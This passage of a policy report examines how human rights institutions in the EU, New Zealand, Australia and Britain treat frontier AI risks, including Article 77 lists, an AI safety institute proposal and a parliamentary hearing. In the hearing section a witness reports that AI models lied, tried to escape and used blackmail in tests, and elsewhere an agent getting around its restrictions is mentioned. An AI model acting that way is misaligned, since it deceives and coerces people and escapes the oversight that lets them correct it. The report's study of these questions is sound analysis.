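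One defence of this ranking is that the legal definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. If a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men, the harm may be widespread, but much weaker models do the same, so the risk is arguably not specific to those capabilities. Help with designing a pathogen fits the definition much better. But under this ranking, "fundamental rights" covers only what remains after the drafters have taken out weapons and loss of control. An attack with an engineered virus would violate the right to life on an enormous scale, and a human rights institution that searched the Code for human rights risks could easily miss this.

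### Which institutions states have listed

Each EU country had to publish a list of its Article 77 bodies by 2 November 2024. The lawyer Federica Paolucci notes in *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act* that this deadline attracted less comment than others and that Italy missed it. By May 2025 only Italy and Hungary had no list, according to *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). By June 2026 every member state had one, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

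Gyftokosta counted 210 bodies in the other 25 countries on 2 May 2025. Belgium, Germany and Spain each listed more than 20, which she attributes to their regional governments, so the number of bodies a country lists is a poor measure of how seriously its government takes rights. Her breakdown shows how many countries listed each kind of body.

| Kind of body | Countries that listed at least one |
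|---|---|
| Data protection authority | 21 |
| Ombudsman | 18 |
| Equality body | 14 |
| Media regulator | 13 |
| Labour inspectorate | 11 |
| Children's or youth authority | 9 |
| Human rights institution | 7 |
| Electoral authority | 7 |
| Consumer protection body | 6 |

The figure of seven probably understates how many countries listed their NHRI, because in several of them the NHRI is an ombudsman. Some individual lists show this.

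| Country | Date | NHRIs and equality bodies listed |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 31 October 2024 | IHREC, which is both |
| Spain | Notified on 31 October 2024, updated later | The national Ombudsman, which is the NHRI |
| Greece | 12 November 2024 | The National Commission for Human Rights, which is an NHRI, and the Ombudsman, which promotes equal treatment |
| Cyprus | November 2024 | The Commissioner for Administration and the Protection of Human Rights, who has both roles |
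| Austria | Undated | The Ombudsman Board, which is the NHRI |

The Irish list comes from the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU’s AI Act* (2024), the Spanish one from AESIA's *Authorities protecting fundamental rights*, the Greek one from the campaign group Homo Digitalis, the Cypriot one from Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and the Austrian one from Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*. A rights institution is often one of many bodies listed. Ireland's nine, for example, also include its electoral commission and environmental protection agency.

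Greece's choice exposes a problem with the Article 77 category, which may exclude the Greek body whose remit best fits frontier risk. That body, the Greek National Commission for Human Rights, advises on almost every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the right to life, whereas the data protection authority's remit centres on privacy and personal data. But according to Gyftokosta, a European Commission note explains that Article 77 is for bodies that supervise or enforce the law, and that purely advisory functions do not count as supervision. Although the human rights commission can request information and visit sites, its role is mainly advisory and it cannot impose penalties. The data protection authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover.

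### What the 2026 regulation changed

The Commission proposed the amending regulation in November 2025, and the EU institutions agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, according to ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the regulation was published on 24 July and was due to take effect three days later.

IHREC had sent its views to the Irish government in December 2025. It worked with Equinet and the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), and said it shared their concerns about the proposal. Its main requests on the AI Act had mixed results.

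| What IHREC asked for | What the regulation provides |
|---|---|
| Rights bodies keep the power to request documents directly from developers and users | Article 77 requests go through the market surveillance authority, but rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws |
| Developers still have to register systems that they claim are exempt from the high-risk rules | Registration stays, with less information |
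| The high-risk duties start on 2 August 2026 | They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The dispute over direct access affected rights institutions the most. IHREC feared that the market surveillance authority would become a "gatekeeper" that could delay requests, filter the information and weaken the independence of the bodies asking for it. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union described the change as a way to reinforce cooperation. They also gave the authority an express duty to grant access, which the original text lacked. Much will depend on whether the authorities have enough staff to answer promptly. An equality body that can already demand documents from employers under national law loses little, but a mainly advisory institution may have no way to obtain them except through the authority.

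IHREC welcomed the proposal to remove the restriction to Annex III systems, and the final text removed it. IHREC's letter did not discuss whether rights bodies might use the wider wording to ask about general-purpose models.

The regulation also made the AI Office stronger. The office now supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, as well as systems that a company builds on its own model. It can inspect premises, order companies to give it access to their systems and impose fines. A new clause requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, subject to the budget, but Article 77 has no such clause for national rights bodies.

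### Money for equality bodies, and a treaty

Equality bodies have a right to resources under two separate directives, 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, adopted in May 2024. The directives set minimum standards for equality bodies and require each EU country to give its own the people, technology and money it needs to do its work. Countries had until June 2026 to put these standards into national law. A recital, which explains the law but does not bind on its own, highlights the opportunities and risks of automated systems, including AI. It adds that equality bodies should have the resources to use such systems and to assess whether the systems comply with non-discrimination rules.

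IHREC argued that listing a body under Article 77 gives it more work, so governments must fund it accordingly. This is a reasonable reading of the directives, but they support funding for expertise in discrimination. An equality body could use them to justify hiring a statistician to look for bias in recruitment software, but would struggle to justify hiring a specialist in biological weapons. An NHRI with no equality mandate, such as the Greek commission, cannot rely on the directives.

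The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The convention applies to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. Each state must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but can choose how. States do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. National defence falls outside the treaty.

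The convention has no separate rules for general-purpose models and reserves no kind of AI for a central supervisor. States must identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of the severity and probability of harm. A very severe harm would therefore deserve attention even at a low probability, at least on paper. States must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. A state that gives oversight to a new body must promote cooperation, where practicable, between that body and its existing human rights institutions. So an NHRI could have a stronger legal basis under the convention than under Article 77 for asking its government about catastrophic misuse, though the convention does not oblige any institution to ask.

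### What ENNHRI and Equinet asked for

According to IHREC's letter, the two networks objected in late 2025 to any suggestion that a body must give detailed reasons before it can see documents under Article 77, since the law required a "reasoned request" only for tests. They also had concerns about the proposed changes to registration, direct access, the start of the high-risk duties and data protection law. IHREC summed up the networks' message as a call for governments to reject any "broad dismantling" of protections.

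These requests are practical, and several would help the woman in Dublin. None of them concerns the systemic risk of general-purpose models or the national security exemption, partly because the networks had many other parts of the proposal to oppose.

The letter is poor evidence of what either network wanted during the negotiations on the Act, between 2021 and 2024, or on the Code and the Framework Convention. Both networks' positions in those years on general-purpose models, systemic risk and the national security exemption should therefore be recorded as "open" rather than "absent". They did have an opportunity to contribute, since nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the Code, and the drafters invited civil society and academics as well as AI companies.

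### Whether the law narrowed the institutions' work

Judging by the dates, rights institutions probably did not adopt their focus on discrimination and due process in response to the Act.

| Date | Rights institutions | European law |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Equinet's board decides to study AI and equality; the Australian inquiry begins | |
| 2020 | Equinet and the Danish institute publish their first texts | |
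| April 2021 | | The Commission proposes the Act |
| April 2022 | France's CNCDH publishes its opinion on AI | |
| December 2022 | | EU governments add general-purpose AI to their version of the Act |
| June 2024 | | The EU adopts the Act |
| November 2024 | | Countries must list their Article 77 bodies |
| July 2025 | | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |

Equinet chose its subject before a draft of the Act existed. The Australian Human Rights Commission concentrated on decisions about individuals, though it was never subject to the Act. The draft may have had more influence on the CNCDH, which was advising on it, but rights institutions were concerned with surveillance, human review and fair treatment well before 2021.

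The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already let rights bodies request documents and tests, but only for the high-risk uses in Annex III. It had no rules for general-purpose models. When lawmakers added those rules later, they created a separate system of supervision and left the rights bodies' powers much as they were. Article 77 may therefore omit models because the rules for them came later, not because anyone had decided that rights institutions should have no role in supervising them. Either way, lawmakers gave these institutions a role that matched their existing work.

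The law could still make that focus harder to change. An institution with a small AI team now has documents to request, tests to attend and incident reports to read, nearly all of them about particular uses of AI. Training may also concentrate on particular uses. For example, a Council of Europe report comes from a project to help equality bodies deal with AI in public administration, which is also the subject of the 2022 British guidance. An institution can still give its government general advice on AI, since Article 77 expressly leaves its other tasks and powers unchanged. But if it advises on biological weapons or loss of control, it will have to find the staff time itself, and the Act gives it no right to see the developer's test results.

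## National reports and advice, 2025 and 2026

Rights institutions in New Zealand, Australia and Britain, which get no powers from the EU's AI Act, still influence AI policy mainly through reports and advice. In 2025 and 2026 this work came closer to frontier risk. New Zealand's NHRI used the term "frontier risks" when it asked its government for an AI safety institute, and a committee of the British Parliament asked witnesses whether superintelligent AI threatened the right to life. The Australian and British NHRIs spoke mostly about discrimination, privacy and accountability.

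### The New Zealand report

The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies*, published in August 2026, is the most detailed of these texts. An expert group with knowledge of machine learning, ethical AI and Indigenous rights advised on it, and three independent reviewers commented on it.

The commission relied on human rights law and Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Māori text of the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. It concluded that the government must do more than consult Māori, because as treaty partners they should have real influence over how public bodies govern and use AI.

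Its central argument is that AI is infrastructure. Governments plan roads and water supplies decades ahead and answer to the public for them, and the commission wanted them to do the same for digital systems. Because an infrastructure failure can affect everyone at once, this approach suits large-scale dangers better than the Australian project's focus on decisions about individuals. But the commission mostly used it to argue for long-term planning, fair access and more domestic control.

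The separate summary of the New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* lists two recommendations and three groups of supporting measures, which the commission calls "system enablers".

| Part | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Recommendation 1 | A national digital infrastructure strategy, with one point of accountability |
| Recommendation 2 | A national method for assessing risks to human rights and Te Tiriti, for public bodies and companies |
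| Enabler 1: people and communities | Māori data sovereignty, digital access, AI literacy, support for workers |
| Enabler 2: government | A register of public-sector algorithms, complaints procedures, a system for reporting harm, an AI safety institute |
| Enabler 3: law | Rules on accessibility, sexual deepfakes, transparency, critical cyber infrastructure, smart glasses, social media and the liability of transnational technology companies |

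### Language models and agents

The New Zealand Human Rights Commission described three stages in building a large language model. In pre-training, a developer collects most of the public web that it can scrape, along with selected books and code, and trains a neural network to predict missing or next words, trillions of times. This produces a statistical map of patterns in the text. In post-training, the developer uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset and human feedback to influence the model's tone, the positions it takes and what it refuses to do. In deployment, someone builds the model into a product and adds safeguards, such as systems that identify harmful outputs.

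The commission wrote that most current AI governance measures, including safety evaluation, apply at deployment, when the model already has its abilities. It also warned that nobody can meaningfully remove individual items of data from a trained model. It was referring to personal and cultural material, but the same difficulty would apply to instructions for culturing a virus.

It then described agents, language models with tools that let them act for a user, such as by browsing the web, running code or sending messages. The design choices that matter most are the agent's access and autonomy. Access covers which systems and files the agent can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. Autonomy depends on whether the agent follows a fixed procedure, decides on its own steps or has to wait for a person's approval.

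The harm a hospital's booking agent could do depends on its permissions and on whether a person must approve its changes. If it can only read the list of operations, the worst it can do is probably reveal private information. If it can also change the list, it could cancel operations by mistake, though a clerk who had to approve each change might notice. Without that approval, staff might discover the error only when patients failed to arrive. On the scale Stix and colleagues proposed, this would be a deviation, because the hospital could disconnect the agent and restore the list. The danger grows as developers give agents more permissions and autonomy.

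The commission wrote that the rights questions about agents follow from these design choices, but it did not work through any of them. Its chapter on risks does not discuss agents.

### Thirteen headings without the right to life

The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's risk chapter covers thirteen rights or groups of rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, health, work, a healthy environment and the rights of children. Under most headings, the commission explains the right and then how AI could affect it.

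The commission gives the right to life no heading of its own, but mentions it in a later chapter as an example of a right that states must guarantee immediately and in full. This omission affects which risks an author using the method will find. An author who starts with privacy will think of data collection, and one who starts with work will think of automation. An author who started with the right to life would have to ask how AI might kill people, and would soon consider weapons and attacks on essential services.

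The commission could also have discussed engineered pandemics under the right to health, since they threaten health as well as life. The health risks it lists include inaccurate diagnosis, biased training data, poor security for medical records and chatbots that may reinforce psychotic delusions. These concerns are reasonable, and for most patients today they are more pressing than an engineered virus.

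Lack of information does not explain the gap, because the commission lists among its sources for the chapter the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which concentrates on frontier risks. The commission also warned that AI affects many more rights than it could cover. That is a fair defence of a selective chapter, but it does not explain why the commission left out a right it considered so fundamental.

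The summary lists seven key risks: misuse of personal data, discrimination, digital exclusion, weak accountability and remedies, job losses, misuse of Māori data, and environmental damage. The list does not include catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

Its largest examples of harm are two welfare scandals. Australia's robodebt scheme issued more than A$1.7 billion in debt notices to about 433,000 people. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used risk scores to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused around 26,000 families. More than a thousand children went into care, and the Dutch government fell over the affair in 2021. Both scandals caused harm on a national scale through decisions about individual households.

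### Harm to a language

The New Zealand Human Rights Commission looked beyond individual decisions to the effects of AI on the Māori language, te reo Māori. It reported that OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech-recognition model, partly on Māori recordings from the open web, including some from tribal broadcasters, without the consent of the speakers or their communities. OpenAI, a foreign company, now runs and profits from the model, and the speakers cannot withdraw their contribution.

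The commission was also concerned about the language itself, because models tend to flatten differences between dialects and lose cultural context. Children who learn from an AI tutor may pick up this flattened version and pass it on, so the damage could last for generations. The communities have no complaint procedure and no relationship with the company.

This analysis of general-purpose models concerns a collective harm that doesn't result from a decision about any identifiable person. The Australian scheme of 2021 covered only AI-informed decisions, so it would have missed this harm. The New Zealand commission could evidently study a hard-to-reverse danger to a whole population. It had a clear reason to choose this one, since Māori experts had already done much of the work and the treaty gave it a legal basis.

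### Attacks on essential systems

The passage on critical cyber infrastructure comes closest to addressing catastrophic misuse. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on New Zealand's Waikato District Health Board took its phone systems offline and forced it to cancel or delay operations. The government later wrote that the attack had "threatened the lives of patients". In January 2026 the country's privacy commissioner opened an investigation into an alleged breach at Manage My Health, a portal that holds the health records of around a quarter of the population.

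The New Zealand Human Rights Commission argued that if a state makes people use digital systems for essential services, it must secure those systems. It asked the government to recognise this as a human rights obligation in its next cyber security strategy and in any new rules on critical infrastructure. The level of security should match the importance of the rights that depend on the system.

This recommendation would help protect hospitals, a likely target of catastrophic misuse, from AI-assisted attacks, because better security makes them safer whatever tools the attacker uses. But the commission did not mention that attackers might use AI, and it asked for nothing from the companies whose models might help them. Better hospital security would also not stop someone from using a model to make a biological weapon.

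### What the safety institute would do

The New Zealand Human Rights Commission asked the government to establish an AI safety institute or give the job to an existing body. The institute would be independent, employ technical staff, evaluate AI systems and join the international network of such institutes. Apart from its independence, the proposed institute is closer to Britain's AI Security Institute than to the AI Safety Commissioner that Australia's NHRI proposed in 2021.

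The commission added that the institute should keep a strong focus on existing and emerging harms that affect rights, "not solely long-term or frontier risks". The words "not solely" suggest that it expected the institute to work on frontier risks as well. They also show that the commission knew about these risks and had a view on how much attention they should get, which no text by the Australian Commission between 2018 and 2024 had shown.

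It did not call frontier risks speculative or explain why it feared they would take up too much of the institute's time. A plausible reason is that safety institutes elsewhere have concentrated on testing the most capable models, and a human rights body might worry that a New Zealand institute would do the same and neglect biased welfare software. But it also separated frontier risks from "harms that affect rights", although a biological attack would affect rights more severely than almost anything else in the report.

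The balance would matter greatly in a small institute. If it had ten technical staff and eight worked on public-sector algorithms, the other two could hardly test every important new model for dangerous abilities. They could still study results from others in the international network and warn ministers about them. This may be the most realistic role for New Zealand, which the commission feared would otherwise remain a consumer of AI designed elsewhere.

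The report contains two other phrases that could suggest loss of control. In his foreword, Chief Commissioner Stephen Rainbow lists "decisions moving beyond meaningful human control" among the risks that people warn about. According to the introduction, governance must suit a world in which nobody can simply turn AI off. In context, neither phrase concerns a machine that resists being switched off. The first could refer to ordinary automated decision-making, and the second means that AI is already in cameras, email and search engines.

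### Learning from aviation

The New Zealand Human Rights Commission also wanted a national system for reporting harm from AI, modelled on the one for aviation. New Zealand law requires airlines and others to report safety events, and gives some protection to people who report in good faith, unless they were reckless. A separate commission investigates accidents, and regulators pass on the lessons so that when one operator finds a fault, every operator can fix it.

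For AI, operators would notify an independent body of "consequential failures". The body would publish anonymised lessons, and the law would give reports some protection from liability. For example, if a hospital found that its booking agent had cancelled operations after misreading a date, other hospitals using the same agent could check for the same error before their own patients were harmed.

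This would work well for failures that are frequent and limited. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could learn from crashes, which were terrible but left the rest of the industry able to change. Society could not rely on learning from an engineered pandemic in the same way, because the first one might kill millions. For such risks, the most valuable reports would describe near misses, such as an agent getting around its restrictions without doing any damage. The commission praised aviation for bringing near misses to light, but the term "consequential failures" might not cover them.

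It drew another lesson from pilots, who must periodically prove that they can fly without relying solely on automated systems. It suggested similar checks to make sure that people who supervise AI still have the skill to intervene. Such checks are a good way to address complacency, but they assume that the supervisor has the means to stop the system.

### Benefits, precaution and proportionality

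The New Zealand Human Rights Commission argued that states must consider the benefits of AI as carefully as its risks. Human rights lawyers use a proportionality test to assess whether a limit on a right is justified. The commission wanted the test to also require governments to justify preventing a beneficial use of AI. It warned that an overly cautious system would fail the people it was meant to serve.

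The test is easiest to apply when the benefits and harms are fairly well known. A health ministry can compare the diagnoses a new tool would improve with the errors it would make. The test is much harder to apply to a model that would help millions of people with everyday tasks but has a very small, unknown chance of helping someone cause a massacre. The commission did not explain how to weigh such a risk. It recommended a precautionary approach where children might suffer harm, but did not extend this to attacks on whole populations, which would include children.

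The commission's proposed national method for assessing risk might eventually settle the question. The commission noted that good assessments describe a technology and its uses, identify the people affected, estimate the likelihood, severity and scale of harm, and set out how to reduce it. Assessments would be mandatory for public bodies first, and any binding duty on private companies would need legislation. The commission did not specify which rights, technologies and levels of risk the method would cover, so it may or may not include the right to life and the most capable models.

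### Australia's fact sheet

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Technology* (2026) is a four-page fact sheet from a wider assessment of human rights in the country. In 2025, the government's National AI Plan moved away from the mandatory guardrails the Commission had commented on in October 2024 and relied on existing law instead. The Commission still wanted mandatory guardrails based on risk, along with properly funded oversight and more transparency.

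The Commission also returned to its proposal for an AI Commissioner, saying the government might implement it "to some extent" through the new Australian AI Safety Institute. An institute that tests models could take over the commissioner's task of giving government expert advice, and perhaps that of monitoring trends, but it would be less suited to explaining discrimination law to employers or helping a banking regulator understand automated lending. The Commission did not specify which of the commissioner's tasks the institute might take on. It also did not suggest what the institute should test for, and so missed an obvious opportunity to mention dangerous capabilities.

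Most of the remaining text is about neurotechnology, the environmental effects of data centres, and disinformation. On disinformation, the Australian Human Rights Commission was concerned less with language models than with social media systems that recommend whatever keeps people's attention. It supported a "digital duty of care", which would require platforms to design their services to prevent foreseeable harm. The Commission did not propose a similar duty for AI developers, though one could be a sensible way to address dangerous models.

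The Commission's priority was for the government to carry out the recommendations in its reports on technology and neurotechnology. The first, published in 2021, came out before ChatGPT and contains no recommendation on general-purpose models. The Commission's main request on AI in 2026 therefore dates from before the models that had since changed the debate, though an institution may reasonably repeat advice that a government has ignored.

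### An article in July 2026

On 15 July 2026 Australia's Prime Minister announced a new framework for AI, with an Office of AI in his department and Australian standards for the technology. Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay replied the next day in two newspapers. She welcomed the announcement in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia's AI Future* (Finlay, 2026) but argued that human rights had to be an express part of the framework.

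Finlay wanted the government to ask who benefits from AI, who bears the risk, who is accountable when something goes wrong, and whether people can challenge decisions that affect them. Her examples of harm were inequality, misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, and opaque decisions about jobs and services. She argued, as the Commission had in 2021, that people will not trust AI unless they believe it is fair and safe.

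The question of who bears the risk applies well to frontier AI. A company that releases a powerful model receives the profits, while strangers who never used the model could die if someone misuses it. Finlay did not apply the question this way. She wrote that Australia should not compete by lowering standards or leave difficult questions until later, but she did not name loss of control or mass harm among those questions. Her piece was a short newspaper article, so the omission is weaker evidence of her views than a gap in a long report would be.

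### A parliamentary committee asks about extinction

In July 2025, Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a parliamentary committee and not an NHRI, opened an inquiry into AI with a particular focus on privacy, discrimination and bias (Computer Weekly, *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*). The inquiry aims to find out what regulation might be needed to protect human rights when people develop and use AI (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*).

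Ministers had promised a bill on AI, and the government described its subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In early evidence, a witness argued that the bill would concentrate too much on the most advanced models and leave systems such as ChatGPT without adequate rules, according to a UK Parliament transcript from October 2025. New Zealand's "not solely" reflected a similar concern that work on future dangers would displace work on present ones.

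The Joint Committee on Human Rights turned to future dangers on 17 December. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), begins with the chair, Lord Alton, saying that many people worry about an AI that could design novel pathogens or hack into computer systems. He also quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that machines could supersede humans, and wanted to know what such machines would mean for the survival of the human race. Australia's NHRI had also cited Hawking, in 2018, but to make a point about human identity.

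One of the two witnesses was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety. He argued that AI companies are building something they cannot control, and that none has published a credible explanation of how it would control a superintelligent system. He said existing models had lied, tried to escape and used blackmail in tests. He cited prediction markets that expected AI to match human abilities between 2027 and 2030, and put the probability at about 90%. He said superintelligence would probably follow soon afterwards, because AI systems would help build better ones.

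The other witness, Ethan Mollick, studies the effects of AI on work and education at the University of Pennsylvania. He was more sceptical about superintelligence but would not dismiss it. He said that forecasts had been unreliable. In 2022 some of the world's best forecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in 2025. The example supports Yampolskiy's view that progress can be very fast, but it is also a reason to doubt the forecasts he relies on.

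Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked Yampolskiy and Mollick how worried they were about superintelligent AI on a scale of one to ten, and described the right to life as the most fundamental human right. Yampolskiy answered 11. Mollick answered four or five, but told the committee it should still listen to people who gave higher numbers. Swayne needed no technical expertise to connect the danger with a human right.

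### Two proposals for the government

At the end of the session, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked what it should recommend. Yampolskiy wanted Britain to declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a threat to national security and ban its development. He also wanted it to seek similar bans abroad. He said research could resume if scientists found a way to keep such systems under control indefinitely. He cited the international rules on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as precedents.

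A British ban would not protect people in Britain from a system built elsewhere, so the proposal depends heavily on international agreement. It also requires a way to tell prohibited research from useful research. Yampolskiy suggested looking at the training data, because a general system needs a very wide range of data, while a tool for a biological problem might need only DNA sequences. Checking the data could help prevent loss of control, but it is less useful against deliberate misuse, because a model trained only on biological data might pose no danger of taking over and still help someone design a pathogen. Yampolskiy accepted that his measures would at best delay the problem.

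Mollick proposed a body that would closely follow the most advanced models and help the government respond quickly. He cited an OpenAI study in which experts compared AI models' work with that of experienced professionals. They preferred the best model's work about 48% of the time in the summer of 2025, and a newer model had passed 70% by December. Rules based on last year's systems would therefore soon be out of date. He noted that regulators tend to confuse generative AI with older software that scores or classifies people, although the two raise different fairness problems. He also proposed public investment in a few beneficial uses, such as tutoring.

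The two proposals could work together, since a ban would need someone who can tell when a developer is approaching the limit. A body like Mollick's could also monitor agents and bias, so it would face less of a trade-off between present and future harms than some critics of safety institutes fear.

Both proposals came from witnesses, whose evidence does not show what the committee itself believes.

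### The British NHRI's evidence

On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned the EHRC alongside Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law (transcript in *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Lord Alton began by asking whether AI could cause any harms, including harms to human rights, that fell outside the three bodies' powers.

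Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, listed the rights at stake as privacy, a fair trial, non-discrimination, and freedom of association and assembly. She did not mention the right to life. Her later examples included the tax authority's use of data to find people who had supposedly left the country while claiming child benefit. In 63% of cases, they had not left permanently. She also described a delivery driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software did not recognise him. He could afford to go to court only with the EHRC's support.

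She mentioned general-purpose models once, to illustrate that AI ranges from specific tools such as facial recognition to models such as ChatGPT and Grok. Baroness Chakrabarti had asked whether AI needed its own regulator, as medicines do. Stephenson called this a live debate and said the government should first give existing regulators enough money to work together. Lord Alton told the witnesses that the committee was interested in the idea of a single regulator.

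Lack of money seriously limits the EHRC's work. Stephenson said the government set its budget at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to carry out its statutory functions, and had kept it at that level, though a small increase was expected in the coming year. Ofcom told the committee that it had around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Stephenson said that with more funds the EHRC would work on social security, criminal justice, assistive technology for disabled people, and helping other regulators understand equality and human rights. She did not list testing advanced models, so extra money alone would probably not have led the EHRC to work on frontier risk.

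### A gap that no regulator named

Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he could not immediately think of an AI harm that none of the three regulators covered, though he acknowledged that some cases, such as chatbots, were uncertain. The gap in regulation appears to be larger than this, for example when someone asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon.

The Information Commissioner's Office has authority where someone processes personal data, and instructions for growing a virus contain no personal data. Ofcom's online safety powers cover search services, pornography providers and platforms where users share content. Breeze said that some new chatbot activities did not fall squarely within those powers. The Human Rights Act binds public bodies, not private AI companies. The Equality Act does apply to companies, but a chatbot that explains how to grow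 a virus has not discriminated against anyone by doing so.

The three regulators might still have powers over other things the company did, but none has a general power to stop it from releasing the model. Stephenson confirmed this for the EHRC when Chakrabarti asked about prior approval. Breeze later said Ofcom found its work with the AI Security Institute useful because Ofcom had no powers over the earlier stages of AI development. William Malcolm, the data protection witness, accepted that there were open questions about foundation models.

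No committee member asked the regulators directly about pathogens or superintelligence, although several had been at the December session. The lack of a direct question partly excuses Stephenson's silence on these subjects, but the opening question was broad enough to include them. She told the committee that governments have a positive duty to protect human rights and often fulfil it through other laws, such as data protection law, which helps protect privacy. She did not suggest a law on dangerous AI models, although one could protect the right to life in the same way.

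Lord Alton said that the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commissioner had also sent the inquiry written evidence on the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement under which some EU law still applies in Northern Ireland.

### Korea and other regions

The New Zealand Human Rights Commission cited several NHRIs as examples for its own work. South Korea's commission followed its 2022 guidelines with a comprehensive human rights impact assessment tool for AI, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights has written detailed guidance on assessing high-risk AI systems. If New Zealand adopts their methods, it could also take on their limits, because an assessment that starts from a known use is hard to apply to a model that has no known use.

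The table applies the three questions to the texts from 2025 and 2026. It includes the December hearing for comparison, although the hearing's content came from politicians and academics.

| Text | General-purpose models | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand report, August 2026 | Analysed | At most named, as part of "frontier risks" | At most named, as part of "frontier risks" |
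| Australian fact sheet, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Finlay's article, July 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EHRC's oral evidence, February 2026 | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Parliamentary hearing, December 2025 | Analysed by witnesses | Named by the chair | Analysed, and the subject of a witness's recommendation |
| Korean assessment tool | Open | Open | Open |

The New Zealand entries are not higher because the commission did not explain either danger or ask for any particular action on either. They could arguably be higher, since a safety institute that worked "not solely" on frontier risks would still work on those risks.

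The Korean commission's advice on the country's AI Basic Act is also an open question, as is any evidence Canada's human rights commissions gave to the Senate. The same applies to institutions in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia. New Zealand, Australia and Britain are wealthy countries with similar legal traditions, so their texts are a poor guide to what an NHRI in Kenya, Brazil or Indonesia may have told its government.

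## The global alliance and the UN High Commissioner, 2026

NHRIs also speak jointly through GANHRI. Its members met in April 2026 to discuss digital technology, but their draft joint statement does not mention frontier AI risk. Five months later Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told governments that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. Türk, the UN's most senior human rights official, does not speak for NHRIs, though his office works closely with GANHRI.

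### The April statement

More than 300 people from NHRIs, UN bodies and civil society attended the annual meeting in Geneva from 30 March to 1 April, according to GANHRI (2026). The conference on digital technology drew on a survey of GANHRI's members. Amina Bouayach, GANHRI's chair, warned that AI and digital technologies were changing the world so fast that they might test human rights defenders' ability to respond.

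The outcome statement by GANHRI (2026) has 41 paragraphs. The copy on the website of Timor-Leste's NHRI is headed "Draft Outcome Statement" and is missing a few words, so the adopted text may differ.

| Subject | Paragraphs | What GANHRI's members request |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and misuse of personal data | 5, 15 | Laws against unlawful or arbitrary surveillance |
| Profiling and automated decisions | 5, 12, 16 | Clear legal rules, human oversight, explanations and a way to contest decisions |
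| Online violence and harassment | 9, 15 | Laws and remedies that take account of gender |
| Exclusion from digital services | 19, 20 | Accessible services, with a non-digital alternative |
| Censorship and internet shutdowns | 21, 23 | No broad shutdowns, and no use of harmful content as a pretext for censorship |
| Environmental damage, including data centres' use of water | 13, 14 | Digital policy that follows environmental law |
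| Military and security uses of AI | 17 | Safeguards, oversight and respect for the laws of war |

None of the 41 paragraphs mentions general-purpose models, catastrophic misuse or loss of control, under these or other names. The members list the most affected rights as privacy, freedom of expression, equality, participation, due process and access to a remedy, and add that the list is incomplete. Danger to life comes up only once, in the paragraph on military AI.

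Some of the members' reasoning would still support action on frontier risk. They warn that technology is advancing faster than legal safeguards in many countries, so harmful practices may become normal before anyone has understood or regulated them. This is an argument for acting before the evidence is complete. They also note that digital technologies cross borders while oversight remains fragmented. That problem applies to a dangerous model built abroad as much as to a foreign social media platform.

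In the second part of the draft, the members themselves promise to advise parliaments on AI, follow up complaints, train their staff and support a platform within GANHRI for sharing what they learn about new technologies. The platform could help them deal with frontier risk cheaply. Few NHRIs can afford a specialist in biological weapons or AI safety, but one with access to such a specialist could brief the others.

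A joint statement has to suit institutions with very different resources and governments, so it tends to cover subjects that most of them already handle. If it leaves out a subject, that is poor evidence of what any one member thinks about it.

### Military AI and the duties of developers

In paragraph 17, GANHRI's members express concern about AI and neurotechnology in "military and security management contexts", including autonomous and predictive technologies. Several national institutions had left autonomous weapons out of their work on AI, so the paragraph fills a gap. But it concerns the conduct of armed forces and security agencies, so it does not cover someone who plans a biological attack with a commercial chatbot. It also does not cover loss of control, which is a different problem from autonomous targeting, since a drone that selects its own targets may kill unlawfully while its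 operators can still recall it.

The members ask for "rigorous human rights safeguards and oversight" but not for a ban on any weapon. A government could develop a fully autonomous weapon and claim to have met this request.

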